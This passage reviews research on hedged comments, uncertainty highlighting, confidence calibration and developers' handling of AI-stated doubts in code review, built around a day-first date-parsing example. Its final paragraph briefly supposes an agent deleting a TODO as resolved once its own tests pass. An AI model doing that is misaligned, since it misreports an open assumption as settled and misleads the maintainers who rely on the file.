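Acceptance can fall without any improvement in the code that developers keep. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes the aim as guiding reviewers to place the correct level of trust in the correct parts of a change. The earlier example of 200 functions, of which 50 fail, shows why a single acceptance rate can't measure this. Suppose the model hedges 50 functions, and developers accept 60% of those and 80% of the rest, whether or not the code works. They accept 150 functions wherever the hedges go, but how many of the accepted functions work depends on whether the model hedged the ones that fail.

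| Where the 50 hedges are | Extra faulty functions rejected | Extra working functions rejected | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on faulty functions | 10 | 0 | 75% |
| On 20 faulty and 30 working functions, as in the example | 4 | 6 | 75% |
| Placed at random | 2.5 on average | 7.5 on average | 75% |

If a study reported only the drop from 80% to 75%, readers could not tell which of these cases had occurred. A manager might conclude that the hedges had made developers more careful or the tool less useful.

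The value of the hedges also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the middle row, they are worth having if accepting a faulty function does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a working one. Hedges placed at random are worth having only if it does more than three times as much. Accepting a faulty function may well be that harmful in payment software, where a misread date can send money on the wrong day, but it probably isn't in a script that someone will run once and delete.

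Some readers check the AI's answers, so they treat right and wrong ones somewhat differently. In the exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, such hedges improve decisions only when more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points and lowered it by 11.7, so their threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough, but they show how much the experiment depended on its unusually inaccurate AI. Half of its answers were wrong, so even randomly placed hedges of either kind would have improved decisions. On a coding model that fails 10% of the time, randomly placed hedges would do more harm than good unless accepting faulty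 code were much worse than rejecting correct code.

A more recent experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), tested the placement of hedges. It studied doubt about what an expression refers to, so its results don't transfer directly to code. In one version, the researchers used the right answers to put hedges only on turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, a statistically significant drop, while their acceptance of correct turns fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%. Hedges can evidently help people reject more mistakes without rejecting many more correct turns, provided that the hedges appear only on mistakes.

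In another version, the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, measured by how widely its probabilities were spread over the possible answers. Of the hedged turns, 69% were wrong, compared with 40% in the example of 200 functions. Even so, acceptance of hedged mistakes fell only from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of hedged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%. For every 100 hedged turns, people would accept about 11 fewer wrong ones and about as many fewer correct ones. Neither the fall on hedged mistakes nor the fall on correct turns overall was statistically significant, so the balance is uncertain.

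Acceptance may have fallen more for the right turns because it started higher. People already rejected over 40% of the mistakes before any hedge appeared, presumably because many of them looked wrong. The same could happen in code review. A developer is likely to reject a function with an obvious fault regardless of its comment, so a hedge there changes little. A hedge could make more difference on the day-first date function, which looks correct, but a needless hedge could equally reduce acceptance of a working function, which also looks correct.

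Hedging some mistakes may also make people more likely to accept the rest. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance of unhedged mistakes rose from 56% to 62%. This could be chance, but if it is real, people took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the turn was safe. Kim and colleagues found no such effect on wrong answers. If a coding model normally writes `# Assumes` above its guesses, developers might learn to skip functions without that comment, and any unmarked guess would then get less scrutiny than before.

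To test the effect of code comments directly, researchers would need to show both working and faulty functions in three versions, with no comment, a plain comment and a hedged one, while keeping the code identical. They would also need to record edits separately from rejections. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one from 59% to 34%, they would need about 60 independent judgements of faulty code per version. For a fall as small as the one from 80.9% to 74.8% in the medical experiment, they would need more than 700 per version.

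## Does highlighting uncertain code help, and which form do developers prefer?

Researchers have tested coloured highlights directly with developers, but not hedged comments. In the main experiment, highlighting code that other programmers had changed saved some time, while highlighting low-probability tokens made no measurable difference.

### Three versions of the same completion

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave three easy Python problems from LeetCode to 30 programmers at a large American technology company. Half had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI code completion tool. For each problem, the programmers had ten minutes to correct a faulty completion that OpenAI's Codex model had written in June 2022. They could run the code and a set of unit tests.

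The completions had different faults. The "Ugly Number" task is to check whether a number has any prime factors besides 2, 3 and 5. Codex got the overall logic right but used syntax that doesn't exist in Python and gave the function the wrong name. The completion for "Base 7" added an unwanted "0" to every result, and the one for "Most Common Word" needed two small corrections.

Each participant solved one problem without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers randomized the order of the problems and which of the three versions each problem used. The code for each problem was the same in all three versions.

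The researchers built an "edit model" to find the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. Nine other programmers corrected the completions beforehand, six for each problem. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it. The tool highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed, a total of 203 characters across the three problems. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the token probability threshold at 0.694, which would highlight 205 characters.

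### What the highlights changed

Acceptance in this study means survival. A token survived if the participant did not edit it, delete it or turn it into a comment.

| Average result | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens that survived | none shown | 73.9% | 35.3% |
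| Other tokens that survived | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | none shown | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Participants were about a minute faster with the edit model's highlights than with token-probability highlights, a statistically significant difference. They were also 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). The ten-minute limit probably made the measured benefit smaller, because 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or token-probability highlights, compared with 44% with the edit model's.

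The differences in tests passed were not significant. Participants who saw the edit model's highlights had the highest average on all three problems, so the highlights may have helped, but 30 people were too few to tell. Faster work also may not always have been better. On "Ugly Number", the participants who finished in time without highlights passed every test, while those who finished in time with the edit model's highlights averaged 50%. Both groups were very small, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

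Most of the gap between 35.3% and 87.1% survival comes from the choice of tokens, because the edit model picked out code that people tend to change anyway. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' version without highlights, 53.5% of the same tokens survived, so the highlight itself seems to have lowered survival by about 18 percentage points. For the low-probability tokens, the same comparison gives a fall of only about three points, from 76.8% to 73.9%. Colour alone therefore did little to make people edit code, and it seems to have worked only where they could see something worth changing.

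### Why token probability marks harmless choices

A model may give a token a low probability only because several names would have worked equally well, and it can give a high probability to a mistaken date order.

Highlighting Codex's low-probability tokens can flag correct code and miss mistakes. The highlights marked new variable names, comparison operators and words such as "class", "if" and "return", which often begin a new step where the code could go several ways. In "Base 7", they fell on correct code, while the edit model marked only the unwanted "0". In "Ugly Number", they missed `end`, which Python doesn't use in this way. Codex had begun producing something like Ruby, where `end` is normal, so `end` was probably a very likely next token. Token probability depends on the earlier text, including any mistakes in it.

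One participant said there were so many highlights that they ignored all of them, and another said the highlights were on "stuff that it had gotten right". When asked whether the token-probability highlights were useful, participants on average came close to "slightly disagree".

### A signal that had seen the answers

The experiment's main limitation is that the edit model was trained on people's corrections of the same completions it highlighted. A code editor has to mark code that nobody has corrected yet, so the results show how much a very good signal could help developers, and an ordinary product would probably help less. Even with this advantage, participants rated the edit model's highlights only neutral for usefulness.

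The mistakes also came from an old model. Most of the edit model's highlights fell on "Ugly Number", where Python would reject the foreign syntax as soon as someone ran the file. Current models probably make few mistakes of that sort, and developers need less help finding them. The experiment provides less evidence about code that runs but gives a wrong answer, as the date function does.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general edit model on the records of users' edits that code completion tools already keep. Such a model would learn some matters of taste, because people rename variables that already work. It would also learn people's blind spots. If developers usually leave a day-first date pattern alone, the model will predict that the next developer will too, and the pattern won't be highlighted.

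Repairs that pass hidden tests are a better source of labels in this respect. Gros and Devanbu trained their probes on such repairs but did not test the probes with developers, so we can't use the edit model's time savings to predict how well highlights based on those probes would work.

### Model confidence in 24 million suggestions

Another approach is to correct the model's own probabilities with data from real use. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, using records of 24.8 million Java, Python and Kotlin suggestions shown in JetBrains code editors on about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. All came from Mellum, a fairly small JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters. Developers accepted 26% of the suggestions.

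The researchers corrected the model's confidence with Platt scaling. The fitted curve is S-shaped, and its two adjustable numbers are a and b:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × raw confidence + b))

The corrected probability depends on a, which sets how strongly it responds to the raw confidence, and b, which moves it up or down for all suggestions. If past outcomes give a = 3 and b = −3.5, a suggestion with a raw confidence of 0.9 gets a corrected probability of 31%, and one with 0.5 gets 12%. Bucket collapse happens when a is close to zero. If b is then about −1.05, every suggestion gets about 26%.

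If a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the suggestions in their original order. It can therefore correct a model that is too confident in all its suggestions, but it can't help if the model gives higher confidence to the wrong ones.

Koohestani and colleagues fitted a single curve for correcting Mellum's confidence, using about 20,000 examples in which the model had to fill in a hidden part of an existing file. They then applied the curve to records of real use. Expected calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.09, and the skill score rose from −0.56 to −0.015. But the corrected confidence still predicted acceptance slightly worse than giving every suggestion a 26% chance of being accepted. Separate curves for the three languages brought no consistent gain.

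Part of the trouble may be that the researchers fitted the general curve to one outcome, similarity to hidden code, and tested it on another, whether developers accepted suggestions. The second experiment removed most of this mismatch by giving each developer a personal curve, which started from the general one and changed as that person accepted or dismissed suggestions. The average skill score was 0.020, still below the 0.05 that weather forecasters look for. The least active users averaged 0.009 and the most active 0.024.

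The scores also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.107, so a personal curve probably did worse than the simple guess for many of them. Separate curves for each project did not help, and where a developer had done little work on a project, the average skill score was −0.040. In the abstract for a July 2026 conference talk, Koohestani and colleagues say that a general curve does not consistently make confidence more useful and that personal curves can help when there is enough data.

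### Why a prediction of acceptance isn't a warning

The JetBrains records show what developers did with a suggestion but not whether the code worked. A developer may dismiss correct code after thinking of a better way to write it, or accept faulty code and fix it later. In these records, developers accepted part of a suggestion, rather than all or none of it, in only 0.059% of cases.

A low skill score for predicting acceptance therefore doesn't show that the same confidence would be useless for predicting failures. Earlier tests of whether other models' token probabilities predict correctness had mixed results. The records also include only suggestions that developers saw. Many tools use confidence to choose which suggestions to show. If this one did, the data would lack the weakest suggestions, and the rest would be harder to tell apart.

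Even an accurate prediction of whether developers will accept a suggestion would make a poor warning. Developers accept about a quarter of suggestions, so one with a 35% chance of acceptance is better than average. But a developer who saw "35%" beside a function, or a red line under it, would think the code was probably wrong. The prediction would be more useful for deciding whether to show a suggestion at all.

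For the date function, the two predictions could be opposite. Suppose developers nearly always accept the day-first version because it is short and looks right. A tool trained on acceptance would then give it high confidence, which would be well calibrated as a prediction of acceptance even if half of those developers had American data, with the month first.

### What developers say they want

The evidence on preferences comes from three studies that showed people pictures of possible designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in interviews after their experiment. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in 2022 and then showed designs to 12 others. Koohestani and colleagues worked with three designers, interviewed five developers and surveyed 153 more.

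| Question | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Koohestani and colleagues (interviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much code should one signal cover? | Tokens rather than the whole output; some wanted lines or blocks | Tokens, whole solutions and files all had uses | Several lines |
| Should it show numbers? | Almost everyone disliked them | Hard to interpret without context | Explanations were better |
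| Should users control it? | Yes, with a slider or buttons for sensitivity | Yes, but too many controls would be a burden | Yes, with adjustable thresholds |

People disagreed about granularity partly because they had different decisions in mind. A score for the whole output can help someone decide whether to read it, but doesn't help them find a fault. Highlighting single tokens shows where to look but can fill the screen with colour, and one participant pointed out that a wrong token may make everything after it wrong too. Highlighting lines or blocks is a reasonable compromise. In the date function, it makes more sense to mark the whole pattern `"%d/%m/%Y"` than the letter "d".

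Wang and colleagues also tried a signal for a whole file, which would turn yellow or red if the model had seen little code in that language or with that library. Developers said this would make them more careful before the model wrote anything. But a familiar file could still contain an ambiguous request, such as the one for the date function, which uses one of the best-known parts of Python.

Numeric scores were unpopular because the same score meant different things to different people. One person in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues would "probably just trash the entire thing" if a completion had a low score. A developer who spoke to Wang and colleagues thought that even a 20% solution could be "a win" if it needed only a few changes. Both reactions make sense, because a score of 20% could mean either that a fifth of the code is usable or that there is a one in five chance that all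 of it is right.

Shades of colour were more popular, although not with everyone. They would let a developer with a hundred lines to check start with the most doubtful ones. Most people thought automatic changes to the highlights during editing were distracting, and some suggested a button to update them on request.

A developer who finds the highlights distracting can make the tool less sensitive, but it will then leave more faults unmarked. Several participants in the highlighting experiment assumed that unmarked code was correct, so lowering the sensitivity could give a false sense of safety, especially to a colleague who uses the same editor without knowing about the setting.

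Wang and colleagues treat trust as an attitude, which can differ from what a developer accepts. In their interviews, trust depended on what the tool can do, whether it serves the developer's goals and whether its way of working seems sound. It also varied with the stakes, and one developer trusted Copilot for trial projects but not for production code. Another said that one bad suggestion undid the effect of three good ones. A fixed colour scale can't adjust for these differences. Some of the 12 developers worried that a confidence signal would bias them by discouraging critical thought or making them reject good code, but the study did not measure whether this happens.

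### How much the survey of 153 developers shows

Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers clearly prefer coloured indicators without numbers. The survey supports this less than it seems to, because both designs it compared used yellow without numbers. One put a yellow signal beside an automatic completion, with a message on hovering. The other highlighted doubtful lines in a panel of generated code. The case against numbers comes from the five interviews and from similar remarks in the other two studies.

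Respondents preferred the panel by 76 votes to 55, and 17 rejected both designs. If developers were evenly split between the two, a gap at least this large would appear in about 8% of such surveys. Each design received a median of 3 out of 5 for usefulness and 2 out of 5 for disruption. The respondents saw only still pictures and came from a list of people who had volunteered for the company's research. Most would apparently accept some sort of yellow signal, but they weren't enthusiastic about it.

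### What words can say that colour cannot

Participants who liked the edit model's highlights still complained that they didn't know what to do about them. One could not tell whether to delete the marked word, add something to it or rewrite the line. Another wanted to hover over a highlight and read what it meant. All five developers who spoke to Koohestani and colleagues wanted control over thresholds, and they favoured explanations over numeric scores.

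An underline beneath `"%d/%m/%Y"` has the same problem, since the developer might suspect the slashes or the four-digit year instead of the order of day and month. A comment can explain the doubt, give the other option, state a condition such as "wrong if the dates are American", or note that the code has not been run. Colour is faster to take in and can show degrees of doubt across a long file, which would require many comments.

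Missing code is especially hard to mark with colour. The "Base 7" completion failed on an edge case that the unit tests did not cover. The edit model highlighted the unwanted "0", and deleting it made the code pass the tests. Three of the nine people who had these highlights submitted code that still failed on the edge case, compared with three of ten who had token-probability highlights and two of eleven who had none. The highlights don't seem to have made the mistake more common, but people who made it submitted sooner with the edit model, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 9.1 and 7.5 in the other two groups. They may have relied too much on the highlight, though the numbers are very small.

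Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a mark in the margin where code may be missing. Gros and Devanbu label a token as wrong if the repair inserts something immediately before it, which offers another partial solution because a highlight can then fall just after the gap. But the developer would see a correct token highlighted and couldn't tell that the problem was the missing code before it. A comment such as `# Does not handle an empty date` would be clearer.

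### Highlights with alternatives and explanations

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, combined colour with words. Their tool follows these steps:

1. While one model writes the code, the tool records the other tokens that the model considered at each point.
2. For each alternative, the same model writes the rest of the line.
3. A second, smaller model explains the difference and rates its importance. A new variable name counts as minor, while a safer way to store passwords counts as significant.
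4. The tool combines the importance with the first model's uncertainty and highlights a handful of tokens in red. The developer can open any of them to see the alternatives and short explanations.

The third step addresses the harmless choices that made highlights based on token probability unhelpful. It can also raise the score of a token to which the first model gave a fairly high probability, if one of the alternatives would make a serious difference.

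Eighteen people, mostly students, completed two programming tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and could show up to five complete versions of the code. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. Participants' code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a statistically significant reduction of 31%. Participants also made 71% of their 42 deliberate security repairs with HiLDe.

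The study can't show how much of this came from the highlights. Every password solution written with the ordinary assistant was insecure, and that assistant never suggested the stronger methods in HiLDe's list. Seeing a better option may have mattered more than the red mark that led to it. The list also didn't always lead to a complete fix. In a task about restricting access to one folder, HiLDe users often picked a safer function from the alternatives, but none used the function needed to close the remaining gap. One person using the ordinary assistant fixed the problem completely after reading the documentation.

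HiLDe users took more than twice as long to accept a suggestion, which Anaya González and colleagues interpret as evidence of more careful thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, treated faster work as a benefit. Extra time can count for or against a highlight, depending on whether the developer spends it looking for a known fault or considering a choice they would otherwise miss.

Participants' ratings hardly reflected the improvement in their code. They felt no more in control with HiLDe than with the ordinary assistant (3.8 out of 5 for both), did not find its alternatives significantly more helpful (3.9 against 4.0), and were about equally confident in their solutions (4.4 against 4.5). The paper also reports higher trust in AI-generated code with HiLDe, but the average it gives is lower with HiLDe than with the ordinary assistant (3.39 against 3.72).

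Ratings were also unreliable in the earlier experiment. Of the 30 participants, 13 ranked the tool with the edit model's highlights first, nine preferred the tool without highlights, and eight chose the tool with highlights based on token probability. Some ranked a tool by the code it had given them, even though the code depended on the problem and the researchers had assigned the problems at random. One participant ranked the edit model last "by a long shot" and token probability first because the token-probability tool had supplied Python code that worked. Developers' opinions can help a company identify a confusing or irritating design, but it has to count the remaining faults to find out whether its highlights help developers catch them.

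## What do developers do with stated doubts during review and maintenance?

Suppose the date function reaches a pull request with the comment `# TODO: confirm that the day comes first` above it. The reviewer might ask the data supplier, delete the comment as clutter, open a task for later, or merge the change without noticing the comment. If the comment stays, a maintainer or another coding agent may read it a year later. The studies below measure parts of this process, but none follows individual doubts from an agent's output through review and maintenance.

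| What may happen to the doubt | The closest measurement |
|---|---|
| Somebody checks it | How developers say they review agents' code in general |
| The change goes in without discussion | How many merged pull requests show no exchange with a reviewer |
| Somebody turns it into a task | How often developers put off or hand on an agent's review comment |
| It stays in the file | Which AI-related TODO comments a search can find |
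| Somebody deletes it | None in these studies |
| A later agent reads it | How comments steer models that are writing new code |

### How developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% tried to understand the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). Comparing code with the requirements wouldn't expose the day-first assumption, because the request didn't specify the order of day and month, but a comment or question from the agent might.

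About half of respondents had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Fifty-seven percent found it very or extremely demanding to deal with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete. The same share wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Claude Code may seldom do this, since it stopped to ask in about 3% of turns in the SWE-chat logs.

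Whether developers read a stated doubt may depend on where it appears. Agents ask permission for some actions, such as running a command or opening a file that contains passwords. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance. So even developers who read code carefully might pay little attention to a warning inside an approval request.

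These habits are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondents finished too quickly. None of the figures concerns a doubt the agent itself stated.

The same applies to *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block a pull request written by a person, and 43.9% said they would block one written by AI. They were also more likely to accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes (55.2%, against 28.5% for human-written ones), and less likely to accept test coverage. The uncertainty here is the reviewer's. An agent's note that it had guessed the date order could add to that uncertainty, or could reduce it by giving the reviewer a specific question to ask.

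People may not do what they say they would. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports that Singh and colleagues tested 385 developers and found no supported effect of an AI label on acceptance. In a separate study by Tang and colleagues, knowing that a model had written the code changed how people inspected and repaired it.

Some developers may prefer to check a picture of the change. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers a tool that maps a program's parts and colours those an agent added, changed or removed. The developers used it on their own projects for a week, and it helped them see whether the agent had stayed within the task. A small trial of this kind can't show whether they caught more faults. The map would also help little with the date function, which would appear as one new part in the expected place whichever order it assumed.

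### Long descriptions and silent decisions

The description of a pull request gives an agent plenty of room to state doubts. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it. The median description was 355 words long with Claude Code and 56 without. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of the others went in without further changes. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these pull requests.

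Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the extra length could help reviewers, because the agent may be recording its reasoning. They counted words but not caveats, so the 355 words might include several caveats or none.

A polished description can also make a change look better checked than it is. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, had a language model judge whether pull requests contained suitable evidence of checking, such as an integration test for a changed interface. Across 1,454 matched pairs, the agents' pull requests appeared better checked than people's at all four levels of testing. Adjusting for size, added tests and links to reported issues removed between 34% and 60% of the gap. At one level, the adjusted difference was compatible with zero when measured by a fixed rule that used only the files and ignored the wording. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's verdicts partly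 reflected how a pull request was presented.

Their tool also failed a test they had set in advance, which required it to match human labels at least 80% of the time on 25 pull requests. It matched them between 4% and 60% of the time. The two human raters hardly agreed with each other. If trained raters can't agree on whether a pull request shows adequate checking, an ordinary reviewer probably can't judge that from a confident description alone.

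The reasons for rejection might show whether stated doubts put reviewers off, but reviewers often give none. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, 59 were closed without an explanation. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no clear feedback in 69.0% of the agents' cases and 62.4% of the human ones. Where there was a reason, it was most often that the project had chosen another solution or that activity had stopped.

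Open distrust of AI-written code was very rare. Nakashima and colleagues found it in one of their 545 rejected agent pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues also found one case, in which the contributor withdrew the change over worries about validating Claude's output. The doubt that stopped this merge came from the contributor, not the agent.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to a visible failure by the agent and 31.2% to matters such as duplicate work or inactivity. The remaining third had no usable evidence of the cause. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no corrections by a reviewer and no feedback that led to a revision. Reviewers had visibly shaped 29 of the 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but only one of the 167 from Codex.

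A merge without visible feedback doesn't show whether anyone read the change. If a description included "I took the day as coming first", the reviewer might have known this was right and merged without comment, or might never have reached that sentence. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites research on repositories in which many agent pull requests received no human review, so some doubts in descriptions may have had no human reader.

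None of these pull request studies reports a count of hedges, so their merge rates can't show whether stating a doubt makes a change more or less likely to be merged. A study that did count hedges would still need to compare similar tasks, because an agent might hedge more on difficult changes, which projects are more likely to reject anyway.

### The confidence card

Watanabe and colleagues propose that agents attach a "confidence card" to each pull request, with the plan, the assumptions, the alternatives considered and the edge cases. For the date function, it might read:

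- **Plan:** Read every date in the column with one fixed pattern.
- **Assumption:** The day comes first. The request gave no order.
- **Alternative:** Put the month first if the data came from an American system.
- **Edge cases:** An empty cell or a month written as a word will cause an error.

The card would be useful even without a confidence score, despite its name, because it lists what the reviewer should ask the supplier and what to do if the answer is no.

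Reviewers might take the neat list as complete, although it could include only the assumptions the agent recognized. The card would also lengthen descriptions that already run to hundreds of words, and like them, it would not appear in the file itself.

Watanabe and colleagues studied pull requests that already existed, so their results don't test the card, and nobody else appears to have published a test of it. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes a related package of information for reviewers, but its evaluation is also only planned. It sensibly requires the package to improve the project's judgement enough to justify the effort of preparing and reviewing it. Applying that standard to the card would mean comparing reviewers' decisions, and the time they take, with and without it.

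### When an agent raises the doubt in review

Agents also review pull requests, and developers' responses to their comments are better recorded. A comment such as "this will fail on an empty date" casts doubt on the code even if the agent words it with certainty. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. People marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. A developer can mark a comment as resolved after fixing the code or just to clear it, so these figures do not show what share of the doubts were justified.

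Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and sorted them by the developer's response. In 114, the developer had accepted the point without marking it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67, the developer explained that the agent was wrong.

Developers less often turned a doubt into later work. They put off 25 of the suggestions and promised only four of those for a later pull request. They handed another 31 to somebody else, 23 of them to an agent. The study doesn't trace what happened to the postponed suggestions. It does show that developers defer work after discussion as well as in TODO comments, and the next person may never see that discussion.

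Developers often reply to an agent's comment that the code was deliberate, which shows a limit on what an agent can usefully question. For example, a developer who knows that all the dates come from a British supplier knows that the day comes before the month, but an agent reading the file may have no way to tell. One line in the file giving the source of the dates might make both the agent's comment and the reply unnecessary.

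Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code and 64.6% of those that did not. They tended to act less often on comments that explained a problem through a hypothetical situation or edge case than on those that cited a rule or a benefit, though the effect was small. A hypothetical explanation, such as "Wrong if the dates are American", can be hedged or entirely confident.

Cynthia and colleagues measured length, clarity, relevance, conciseness and type of explanation, but not hedging. Their model used these features to predict what happened to a comment and did only slightly better than guessing (AUC 0.58). The dates are also unclear, because the paper gives a cut-off of December 2023 but dates the newest agent it set out to study a year later.

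### TODO comments that mention AI

After review, a stated doubt may remain in the file as self-admitted technical debt. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, looked for comments that admit both a shortcoming and the use of AI. They ran 196 GitHub searches for phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT" in Python and JavaScript files from November 2022 to July 2025, and found 6,540 different comments. They kept the 96 that contained a debt label (TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX). Two raters read these and removed 15 that involved either no actual AI use or no debt.

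| Type of debt | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 33 | "needs refactoring to a kdata object" |
| Requirements | 17 | "Add parameter to include ingredients from the gpt generated check" |
| Testing | 17 | "test this Copilot generated code" |
| Defects | 11 | "fix this ChatGPT created code" |
| Documentation | 3 | "This comment is generated by ChatGPT, which may not be accurate" |

Not all 81 comments are uncertainty markers, since some describe known faults or missing features. A second classification, by AI's role, is more helpful. In 34 comments, the writer was unsure whether AI-written code was correct or complete. One reads "generated by ChatGPT, don't know how reasonable this is". Writers blamed AI for a definite problem in another 22 and credited it with helping to solve one in 19. The remaining six were unclear. The paper's breakdown of these roles by type of debt mistakenly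 places 21 comments in the testing category, which has only 17.

Testing accounted for 21% of the comments, compared with 2% in earlier research on ordinary technical debt comments. Al Mujahid and Imran suggest that developers use AI for a first version and postpone the checking. Part of the difference may also come from the search itself, because developers have little reason to name ChatGPT in a comment unless its involvement matters to the next reader, as it does when the code is untested.

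The 81 comments can't show how often people doubt AI-written code. The search would miss a comment such as `# not sure this works`, which has neither an AI tool's name nor a debt label, and it did not count AI-written functions without comments.

### Whose doubts are they?

Al Mujahid and Imran treat the comments as developers' own words. A person almost certainly wrote "I have no clue what the regex is doing", about a text-matching pattern that Copilot had suggested. Other examples are less clear. "Modify this component to fit your needs" sounds like a model addressing its user, and Gemini itself could have written "TODO created by Gemini", which appears inside a function that someone had disabled.

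The study doesn't describe any attempt to find out who wrote each comment, such as asking the developers or reading their chats with the model. GitHub's history would not have been enough, because it records who committed a change, not which words that person typed. People probably wrote most of the 34 doubts, so they are poor evidence about how models hedge. The SWE-chat logs would be a better source because they identify the agent's lines.

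### How long does a doubt stay in the file?

Al Mujahid and Imran recorded the content of the comments but not how long they lasted, and they left the question of whether such debts get resolved or accumulate to later research. Their collection would also be misleading for measuring how long comments last, because GitHub's code search covers files as they are now and so tends to find comments that have survived. Suppose developers write two doubts every week, and delete one after a week and the other after a year. On any given day, a search would find about one of the short-lived comments and 52 of the long-lived ones.

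A better study would follow each comment from the change that added it to the change that removed it, and find out why it was removed. Someone may have confirmed the date order, rewritten the function for another reason, or deleted the comment because it looked untidy. Only confirming the date order settles the doubt, and deleting the comment for tidiness leaves the file worse than before because a guess now looks like a fact.

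Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on technical debt in AI-assisted software in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, 73 of them blogs, industry reports and similar material. They found no standard benchmark for such debt and no measures designed for code from language models. A figure for how long stated doubts last in ordinary projects might not apply to AI-written code, because a programmer who leaves a TODO may remember the reason for it, while a developer who merged an agent's comment may never have known why it was written.

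The next reader of a comment may be another agent. The small models that Pan and colleagues tested followed even wrong comments when writing new code, which suggests a risk for maintenance. An agent that finds `# Day first` above the function may use the same order in other functions. If it finds `# TODO: confirm that the day comes first` instead, it has a reason to ask, though it could also delete the TODO as done once its own day-first tests pass.
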